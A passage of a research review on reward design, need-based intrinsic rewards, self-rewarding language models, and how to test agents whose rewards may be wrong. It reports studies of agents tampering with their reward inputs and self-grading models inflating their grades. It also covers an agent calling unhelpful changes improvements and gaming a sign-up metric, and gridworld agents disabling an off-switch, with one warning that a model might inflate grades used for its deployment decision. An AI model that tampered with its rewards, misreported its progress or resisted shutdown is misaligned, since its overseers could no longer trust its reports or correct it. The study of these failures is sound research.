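D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

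r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

At the start, D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The terms in between cancel, and D_T cannot be negative, so the total is at most 0.75. Letting a need build up costs as much reward as relieving it later brings back. With a discount factor γ, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T

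Everything subtracted from D₀ is zero or positive, so the ceiling is still 0.75. The reward resembles potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, but it has no factor γ and no adjustment when the episode ends, so the guarantee from Ng and colleagues does not strictly apply.

Metoyer added this reward to the task reward in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a task reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. Metoyer trained the agent with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for two million steps per run.

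The agent has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. In half of the main comparison, this action instead reset all three needs to 0, which gave the agent an immediate reward equal to its whole current drive. Everitt and colleagues would call this input tampering, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input. The ceiling still applies, because a reset only sets D to 0.

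| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Normalisation is a common step in PPO that puts the learning signals in each batch on the same scale. Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

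### A failure of the learner

These agents gave up the task even though solving it would have earned more reward than resetting their needs. An episode that ends without success earns no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75, however often the agent resets its needs. Solving DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions, earns a task reward of about 0.98, plus reward for relieving needs along the way.

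Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by replaying solutions in the real environment. At the settings where agents had the reset, the best solution tried on each layout used it once or twice before solving the task, and had a discounted return of at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.69 to 0.72 on the same layouts. The check assumes that the whole layout is visible, whereas the agents saw only a 7 × 7 area. However, agents with the same limited view usually solved the tasks when they had no reset.

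The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so it would also be misleading to say that they learned to tamper. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. The DoorKey agents used the reset on 6 to 10 percent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 percent when needs grew quickly, compared with 14 percent for a random policy. That was enough to keep their needs low and earn 93 to 96 percent of the ceiling.

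The formula partly explains this. At the start of an episode, the need is 0.5, and relieving it by picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25. Twenty steps after a reset, at a growth rate of 1/160, the need is only 0.125, and relieving it gives a reward of about 0.016. The reset therefore removes most of the reward that would have guided the agent to the key and the door.

With normalisation on, the added reward was worse than useless for PPO agents that could reset their needs. They solved DoorKey in 1 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents that had only the task reward. In KeyCorridor, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. With normalisation off, agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey, so those runs can't show whether the added reward did harm.

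Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from resetting drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, though this explanation is untested. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, but most never learned to do it again. The experiments used nearly the same PPO settings throughout, including the one that encourages random behaviour, so a differently tuned learner might not fail this way.

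### Charging for the reset

A small penalty for each reset restored learning in DoorKey. The learning-curve area in this table is the average success rate over all of training, so agents that learn sooner score higher.

| Cost per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent on resets | Learning-curve area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
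| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – | 0.90 |

A random policy would use the reset about 91 times in a full episode. With a penalty of 0.1 per use, it would lose about 9 points to gain at most 0.75, so the agent has a strong reason to stop using the reset. Even with the penalty, the agent learned more slowly than one with no reset. The penalty also works only because the designer knows which action to penalise, just as Osei knew every way the cleaning robot could cheat.

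Metoyer set 23 hypotheses before the relevant tests, and the results did not support nine of them. One was that a cost of 0.1 would be too low, with about 3 of 20 runs solved. Another was that many agents would partly learn the task before resetting took over. Of the 77 DoorKey agents that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first, so Metoyer describes the problem as a failure to learn.

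Several of the other failed predictions concerned farming, in which an agent repeats something in the world that earns reward, such as dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey without the reset, and with normalisation on, no agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming did not benefit the agents either, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum while the agent kept relieving its need to grasp. At the fastest growth rate, the farmers lost 1.3 to 1.5 points per episode. Metoyer also predicted farming in KeyCorridor, but every agent there had solved the task by the end of training.

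The results also did not support the hope that growing needs would make agents learn faster, since agents whose needs never grew learned DoorKey about as quickly. When the only need was to explore, agents did worse than with a standard bonus for new views. Most of the original benefit therefore came from rewarding agents for using keys and doors, which is a strong hint about how to solve the task.

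### A searched reward with an unforeseen shortcut

A person designed that reward, and a search might have found a better one. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used an outer loop to choose a similar reward, then tested it on a new task and with a reset that was not available during the search.

Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or changing a door or box. Each need had a weight (which could be negative), an amount of relief and a growth rate, so each candidate had twelve numbers in all. The selection score was the area under the learning curve, averaged over three runs on each of two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup.

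Metoyer compared two search methods, each with 120 candidates. One drew candidates at random, while the other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates later candidates around the best earlier ones. Metoyer then tested the best three from each search in ten new runs per task.

| Search | Scores during the search | Scores in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
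| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

All three CMA-ES rewards did worse in the new runs, and all three random-search rewards did better, which reversed their order. Luck during the search may explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random-search scores rose. The new random seeds may have been more favourable to those rewards, but Metoyer did not test this. Either way, three runs per task were too few to rank the finalists reliably.

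The final test used the best reward from each search, with 20 runs per task. Neither search had used the KeyCorridor task, which was a harder version here than in the earlier study. The table gives the average area under the learning curve.

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Standard bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
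| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs from the earlier study | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The CMA-ES reward clearly helped on the new task, although agents trained with it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for the hand-designed reward. In KeyCorridor, the hand-designed reward counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door. The searched reward had no such information and gave a bonus for the first change to any door or box, so the agent could use up that bonus on the wrong door. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward also had to use general events, the searched reward did much better. These results are good evidence that a searched reward can carry over to a related task, but only one new task was tested, and it also involved a key and a locked door.

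Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward, with and without a free reset. With the reset, the area under the learning curve fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs solved fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The area with the reset was also well below the 0.286 for agents that had only the task reward, although those agents used different random seeds.

The chosen reward gave every need a positive weight, so a reset at the start of an episode gave the agent a reward of 0.64, the most it could get from its needs in a whole episode. The search could have tested rewards whose weights added up to zero or less, which would have made the reward for an immediate reset zero or negative. But the training tasks had no reset, so these rewards had no advantage in them.

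The outer loop selected rewards for success at the actual task, so it did not inherit a wrong objective. But selection can guard only against failures that occur while the outer loop is comparing candidates. If the reset had been available during the search, the winning reward would have scored about 0.14 on DoorKey instead of 0.83, and the search would probably have chosen another. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, though this would still miss exploits that nobody foresaw. Metoyer has not tested whether such a search would produce a reward that both helps the agent learn and withstands the reset.

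## Language models that grade their own work

Metoyer added the free reset to the grid worlds as a test. A language model that grades its own answers has a similar shortcut from the start, because it produces the number it is learning to maximise. Developers accept this risk because checking answers takes a lot of work, since someone has to supply solutions to maths problems or tests for computer code. A model can instead get its reward from a grade it writes, agreement among several of its answers, or its confidence.

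### Grades, votes and confidence

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model write out its grades. They began with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only grades that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
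2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity.
4. A training algorithm makes the model more likely to write the highest-graded answer and less likely to write the lowest-graded one.

GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9 percent of comparisons before the model's self-training, 15.4 percent after one round and 20.4 percent after two. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

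Zuo, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler signal in *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer y earns

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common final answer, otherwise 0

The model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. This method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 16.7 to 43.3 percent on the AIME 2024 maths competition, and from 50.6 to 84.2 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

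The third signal does not require the model to grade or compare anything. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ_j log(V p_j)

Here p_j is the probability the model gives to token j as the next token, V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and U gives every token the same probability. KL measures how far p is from U. With a two-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61. Intuitor samples several answers to each question and makes the more self-certain ones more likely. Similar methods reward low entropy, another measure of how concentrated the probabilities are.

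| Signal | Information it uses | Error it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Written grade | The model's ability to judge quality, with instructions and examples from people | A fault the model does not recognise |
| Majority vote | How often separate attempts reach the same answer | A wrong answer that is also the most common |
| Confidence | The probabilities of the tokens | A wrong answer the model is confident in |

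Voting also requires final answers that a program can compare, whereas confidence works for any text. In theoretical work, the grade can itself be a measure of confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which gives guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, describes a version in which an answer's grade is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it.

### Comparisons with correct answers

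In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with several kinds of reward. The table gives the models' accuracy, in percent, on MATH500, the SynLogic logic puzzles, and Operation, one category of another reasoning benchmark.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | Operation | SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH500 | Operation | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
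| Correct answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| Low entropy | 70.8 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 0.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |

Rewards for correct answers worked best in every column. Self-rewards did nearly as well on MATH500 but produced almost no improvement on SynLogic. On BBH, another set of reasoning tasks, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy from 45.2 to 33.6 percent, while rewards for correct answers raised it to 62.7 percent.

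Wu and colleagues conclude that self-rewards help mainly when the model is already good at the task, which they measure by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. The SynLogic results fit this explanation well. Llama's MATH500 results fit it less well, because Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak at maths, yet self-rewards gave it most of the small improvement that rewards based on correct answers did.

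Some of the improvement has little to do with the content of the votes, because the random rewards also raised Qwen's accuracy. It rose by 26.4 points on Operation, almost as much as with voting, and by 16.7 points on MATH500, compared with 28.6 with voting. Qwen had also probably seen many of the MATH500 questions before. Given the first 80 percent of a question, it completed the rest word for word 40 percent of the time. It could not do this for Operation, so memory does not explain the improvement there.

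These problems make the results from *TTRL* harder to interpret, because Zuo and colleagues used a related Qwen model. After test-time training, their model averaged 65.0 percent on three maths tests, compared with 62.0 percent for the best of seven models of similar size trained on labelled data. But their model had the advantage of practising on the test questions.

Zhao and colleagues compared three rewards more directly by training Qwen2.5-3B with each on the same 7,500 maths problems. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4 percent to 63.6 with either correct answers or voting, and to 61.2 with self-certainty. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, self-certainty raised accuracy from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while the other two rewards slightly lowered it. A model trained with self-certainty on programming problems first learned to write valid code, then began to reason before writing it.

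### Why self-rewards sharpen a model's answers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that votes and confidence both make a model favour the answers it already tends to give. They call this sharpening. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the previous version of the model. If the majority answer has probability p, the best possible update under that penalty changes it to

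p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

For example, suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right answer 35 percent. With β = 1, one full update changes these figures to 64 and 21 percent, and five updates bring them to 99 and 0.6 percent. If the two starting figures were swapped, the right answer would reach 99 percent instead. Real training makes smaller updates, but in the same direction.

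Collecting more votes would not correct the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors caused by chance in sampling from those that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. More attempts reduce the first kind, but in this example they would make the vote choose the wrong answer more reliably. Wu, Tan and colleagues write in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how voting can reinforce wrong answers as training continues.

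He and colleagues give a proof that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. These assumptions are not quite enough, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The majority answer can also change, because training on one question affects the answers to others. When Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on MATH500 by voting, the accuracy of the majority answer among 16 attempts rose from 54.2 to 70.5 percent.

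He et al. found both effects in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with low entropy as the reward. They trained it separately on each of 25 problems. Its main answer stayed right or stayed wrong in 22 cases, changed from wrong to right in two, and changed from right to wrong in one. But when they trained it, again one problem at a time, on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it learned to solve two other problems it had got wrong.

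Researchers disagree about how much self-rewards can improve a model. Zhao and colleagues hope that self-rewards will let models keep improving on problems that people can no longer evaluate. Yuan and colleagues hope that a model's grading will improve along with its answers, which is impossible with a fixed grader. He and colleagues think that votes and confidence can only draw out abilities a model already has. This can still be very useful, because a model that solves a problem on some attempts may learn to solve it reliably. The SynLogic results support He and colleagues' view on tasks that a model can hardly do at all. Qwen learned those puzzles when its rewards were based on correct answers, but not when they were based on its own votes.

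### How long the improvement lasts

He and colleagues also tested what happens when training continues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, using majority votes as the reward. At first it did at least as well as a model trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the share of its answers that agreed with the majority kept rising.

The other self-rewards eventually failed too. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and voting lasted longest. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

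When Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned to add an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward but lowered its accuracy. Training stayed stable when the model measured its own self-certainty as it changed, but results from He and colleagues suggest that this stability is temporary. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the improvement last by comparing confidence across several answers and using the signal selectively.

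Self-rewards seem safest for brief training on a small set of questions, as in *TTRL*. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it always collapsed. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers but still improved on two other maths tests, which is further evidence that the improvement does not depend entirely on rewarding correct answers.

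Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under voting also gained more from training on correct answers. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training, and say it needs no correct answers. But they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the reward falls below 1 percent, and measuring that accuracy requires the correct answers.

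He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, such as Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models that checked their own arithmetic learned much better than models rewarded for low entropy. The accuracy of these checks fell around step 200, as the models began to exploit them, but then recovered. They class this as an external reward, although the model still judges its own answers. A proof checker or a program that runs code would be more strictly external, because training the model does not change it.

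### When the grade sets the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study the simplest case, in which the model writes a number and receives that number as its reward. They first prove when an agent gains more by controlling its reward than by doing its task. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that an action which controls the reward is always available and always earns 1, and that no task action earns more than r on average, where r is below 1. With a discount factor γ:

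- Controlling the reward at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
- Doing the task once and then acting as profitably as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ).

The difference is at least 1 − r, whatever the value of γ. For example, if honest work earns at most 0.9, the agent gives up at least 0.1 in reward with each step of honest work. The result may not hold if manipulation is sometimes unavailable or carries a penalty. A self-grading model can still write a good answer and give itself full marks, but the reward no longer gives it any reason to improve its answers.

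Africa and Ting tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

| Version | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The same outside measure |
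| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade versions use the same grading instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the grade set the reward. On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control version.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative when it did not. For arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75 percent of the answers right.

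The 0.55 figure probably overstates how overconfident the models were, because the outside measure for summaries counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score low. The difference between the two versions, 0.37, is better evidence of the reward's effect. The models were small and the shortcut was very simple. Africa and Ting also warn, though they did not test this, that a more capable model might inflate grades that do not set its reward if it understood that people use those grades to decide whether to deploy it.

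### Agents that judge their own progress

Self-grading can also mislead an agent when no training takes place. Some agents work in long loops in which they change something, decide whether it helped, and continue from there. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave an agent six attempts to increase sign-ups on a website with simulated visitors. They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change, running each three times. Before any changes, the site averaged 33.3 sign-ups.

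| Who decides | Changes kept, out of 6 | Kept changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the changes | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| A check on actual sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 changes as improvements, but 56 percent of them lowered the number of sign-ups or left it the same. When the agent itself decided which changes to keep, the site improved quickly and then lost part of its gains. The stronger model was a better judge, but it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. It could detect that a change made a page longer, for example, but could not predict how visitors would respond.

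The zero in the last row is guaranteed, because the outside check kept only changes that increased sign-ups. A second task, which is a fairer test, had five requirements that anyone could check by reading the files, such as including an email field. The stronger model made no mistakes, but half of the changes the agent accepted did not help. Outside checks are therefore most important when success can't be judged from the work itself.

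The agent did almost as well without seeing the sign-up figures. When Park and Choi told it only whether each change had passed the check, the site finished with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 with full feedback. This evidence is preliminary because they ran each version only three times.

An outside check can also measure the wrong thing. In one case, the agent removed the step in which visitors confirmed their email addresses. Sign-ups rose, which counted as progress under the check. The stronger model had rejected a similar change because it would add unverified users, which a real business might well want to avoid.

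### Adding self-assessment to a real reward

A model can also use its own judgement alongside a real measure of success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, do this for tasks in which the agent normally learns only whether it succeeded. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, as a number φ between 0 and 1. The reward is then

total reward = real reward + max(φ − Φ, 0)

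Φ is the highest average success rate the agent has reached so far in any group of attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent has to buy a pink shirt from an online shop, and its best success rate is 0.25. If it finds the right shirt but orders it in blue, it might estimate φ at 0.6 and earn a bonus of 0.35. Once every attempt in a group has succeeded, Φ is 1 and the bonus disappears. Inflated estimates can therefore do the most harm early in training, when Φ is low.

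Zhang and colleagues tested this on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The bonus raised the success rate from 74.7 to 79.7 percent. A similar bonus based on real success instead of φ gave 75.0 percent, so the estimates of partial progress seem to have helped. Results varied by about 3 points between runs, and each method had only three runs.

The full system reached 82.3 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the standard method. But about half of that difference came from a change in how the agent discounted its rewards, and the full system also stored written lessons from earlier attempts.

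The self-assessments became less accurate as the agent improved, even though the model was told whether each attempt had succeeded. In another version, the model had to predict the outcome and was rewarded for being right, which kept its assessments accurate. In the full system, increasing the weight on this reward from 0 to 1 raised the success rate from 75.8 to 82.3 percent. A correct prediction earns the same amount as the real reward for the attempt. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the model gains nothing by correctly predicting failure, even though accurate self-assessment is most needed when an attempt fails.

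## How the two kinds of agent are measured and tested

A model's grades for its own work can diverge from the work's actual quality, so a fair comparison needs a score that neither agent produces. It also needs controls, because the two agents usually differ in more than their rewards, for example in how much training they received.

### The score

Comparing agents by the rewards they each define or are given doesn't show which one behaves better. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour the same, but the agent earns ten times as much. Potential-based shaping also changes an agent's total without changing which behaviour is best. A language model that grades itself can give full marks to anything it writes.

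An agent should be scored by its return on the true objective, computed where the agent cannot reach it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) applies this principle in a set of small test worlds. Each world has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden *performance function* that also takes account of safety. In one world, the route to the goal crosses a square that has a 50 percent chance of freezing the agent there for the rest of the episode, which represents people switching it off. The agent can take a longer route and press a button that disables the switch. Pressing the button gives the agent the highest average reward. But the performance function ignores episodes in which the switch stopped the agent, so leaving the button alone does not lower the agent's hidden score.

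*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives both scores for language models in these worlds. In the off-switch world, the models averaged −1.6 on the visible reward and 41.3 on the hidden score. In another world, a supervisor is present in only half of the episodes and, when present, punishes the agent for stepping on a certain square. There the models averaged 25.8 on the visible reward and 12.3 on the hidden score. The models seem to have done well with the supervisor and badly with the off-switch when judged by visible reward, and the reverse when judged by hidden score.

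Leike and colleagues also tested two standard learners, which maximised the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score where it differed from the reward. They accept that such a test can seem unfair, since the agent never observes the score it is judged on. The test worlds are also tiny, though *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) recasts five similar problems as office tasks, such as a database migration.

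In a test of what happens when the given reward is wrong, the outer loop that searches for rewards must not use the true objective. Otherwise, the search will probably outperform an agent that learns from the wrong reward, but perhaps only because it had better information. A fair test restricts both to the wrong reward or gives both the same extra feedback. Eureka's tests used the same measure to select rewards and compare results, so they can show whether a search helps a limited learner, but not whether it corrects a wrong objective.

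### Controls

Even with the right score, one agent can beat another for reasons unrelated to its reward.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same learner, tuned equally for each reward | One agent had a better algorithm or better settings. |
| Equal total computation, including the search | Extra training made the difference. |
| The given reward alone | The learner would have managed without help. |
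| A generic novelty bonus | Any encouragement to explore would have worked as well. |
| A hand-wired reward with the same information | The gain came from hints about the task, not from the search. |
| Fresh random seeds | The search picked a lucky candidate. |
| Held-out tasks | The reward works only on the tasks used to choose it. |
| Tests registered in advance | The researchers chose the most favourable comparison afterwards. |

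Metoyer's search for a reward based on needs used nearly all of these. Metoyer published the protocol on 28 October 2026, before the search began, and rejected four of seven possible tasks because agents with standard rewards found them too easy or too hard. To count as a meaningful improvement, a result had to be statistically significant and raise the area under the learning curve by at least 0.05. The minimum size matters because a difference can be significant even when neither agent has really learned the task. This happened in one of the earlier study's registered tests, where the two areas were 0.025 and 0.022, and Metoyer excluded it as evidence.

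The comparison does not control for total computation. Choosing the CMA-ES reward took 780 training runs of about two million steps each, or roughly 1.6 billion steps. Metoyer gave random search the same budget, but the agents with only the task reward had no comparable budget for improving their settings.

Tuning those settings could have made a large difference. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tried different values of the setting in 126 combinations of setting, algorithm and task. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests giving each algorithm the same number of combinations of values to try. If that number is six, an algorithm with one setting gets six values, and an algorithm with two settings might get three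 values of one and two of the other.

Testing the winning reward on new random seeds matters because luck tends to inflate its score in the search. If 100 candidate rewards are equally good, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and researchers average three runs per candidate, the top candidate will seem about 0.29 better than it is. With ten runs per candidate, the error is about 0.16. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same bias in ordinary hyperparameter tuning. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing.

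A search for good settings can succeed without showing which method is better. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), tuning on continuous-control tasks often found strong settings long before it gave a stable ranking of the algorithms.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

A reward that works for one learner can fail when researchers reuse it with another. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92 percent of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They warn that such a reward may *overfit*, meaning that it performs better than another reward with the algorithm and settings used for tuning, but worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

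Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of the hunger-thirst world, where the true score was again the number of steps without hunger. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They ranked the rewards by the true score each produced, then changed the learner and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

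| Change to the learner | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Any other pair among four algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes, agents with this reward function spent about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

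The correlations may exaggerate the problem. Each score came from only ten runs, so chance could change the ranking of similar rewards. The researchers also removed only the most obviously wrong rewards from the 5,196. But when they repeated some of the most extreme cases up to 1,000 times, the differences remained.

This kind of overfitting makes later comparisons unreliable. If researchers tune a reward with algorithm A and then use it to compare A with B, A may win only because the reward was tuned for it. If they remove a component of A to test whether it matters, performance may fall because they tuned the reward with that component in place. In the optimal reward problem, by contrast, the aim is to fit the reward to one learner. To compare learners fairly, researchers therefore have to tune the reward separately for each.

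Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this world. Of the experts, 97 percent shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain objective. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one expert's final reward scored 1,031, while a reward the same expert had rejected scored 138,092. Booth and colleagues count all 15 as overfitting. But their test did not account for the algorithm and settings each expert had chosen, so some experts may have picked the best reward for their own agent.

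A more serious finding is that 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Most experts had ranked the four situations by how good each seemed, without considering how rewards add up. One chose these values:

- neither hungry nor thirsty: 1
- hungry only: 0.3
- thirsty only: −0.35
- both: −1

Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent earns 0.3 on each step there, but if it leaves to eat, it risks becoming thirsty and losing 1 per step on the way back. All these results come from one small world, but it was simple enough that one might have expected experts to get the reward right.

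### Comparing rewards without training

Training an agent is a slow way to check a reward, and the result depends on the learner. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Gleave and colleagues, introduced a distance called EPIC that compares two reward functions directly. It first removes any potential-based shaping. In the notation of *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), this step is

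C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + 𝔼[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states, and A an action, drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. The distance is then

d = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between C(r) for the two rewards. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor or a constant, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

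Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, but a small distance can still allow a large loss. For example, an agent might be in a world with 1,000 states and able to stay in any of them. The true reward is 1 in 100 states and 0 in the rest. A proxy is identical except that it gives 2 in one state whose true reward is 0. If all states count equally, the correlation ρ is 0.98 and the distance is only 0.10, but an agent that maximises the proxy stays in that one state and gets no true reward. The distance also depends on the state distribution, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, so it would be larger if the bad state had more weight.

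A later family of distances, introduced in *STARC* (2023), has stronger guarantees. Two rewards rank policies similarly if and only if the STARC distance between them is small. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so a distance has to be well below that to be good evidence that two rewards are similar. Which version of STARC works best in practice is still an open question.

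These distances can measure how misspecified a reward is, but not how much it helps a limited learner. In the corridor, the plain food reward and its potential-based version have an EPIC distance of 0, yet only the second leads the near-sighted robot straight to the food.

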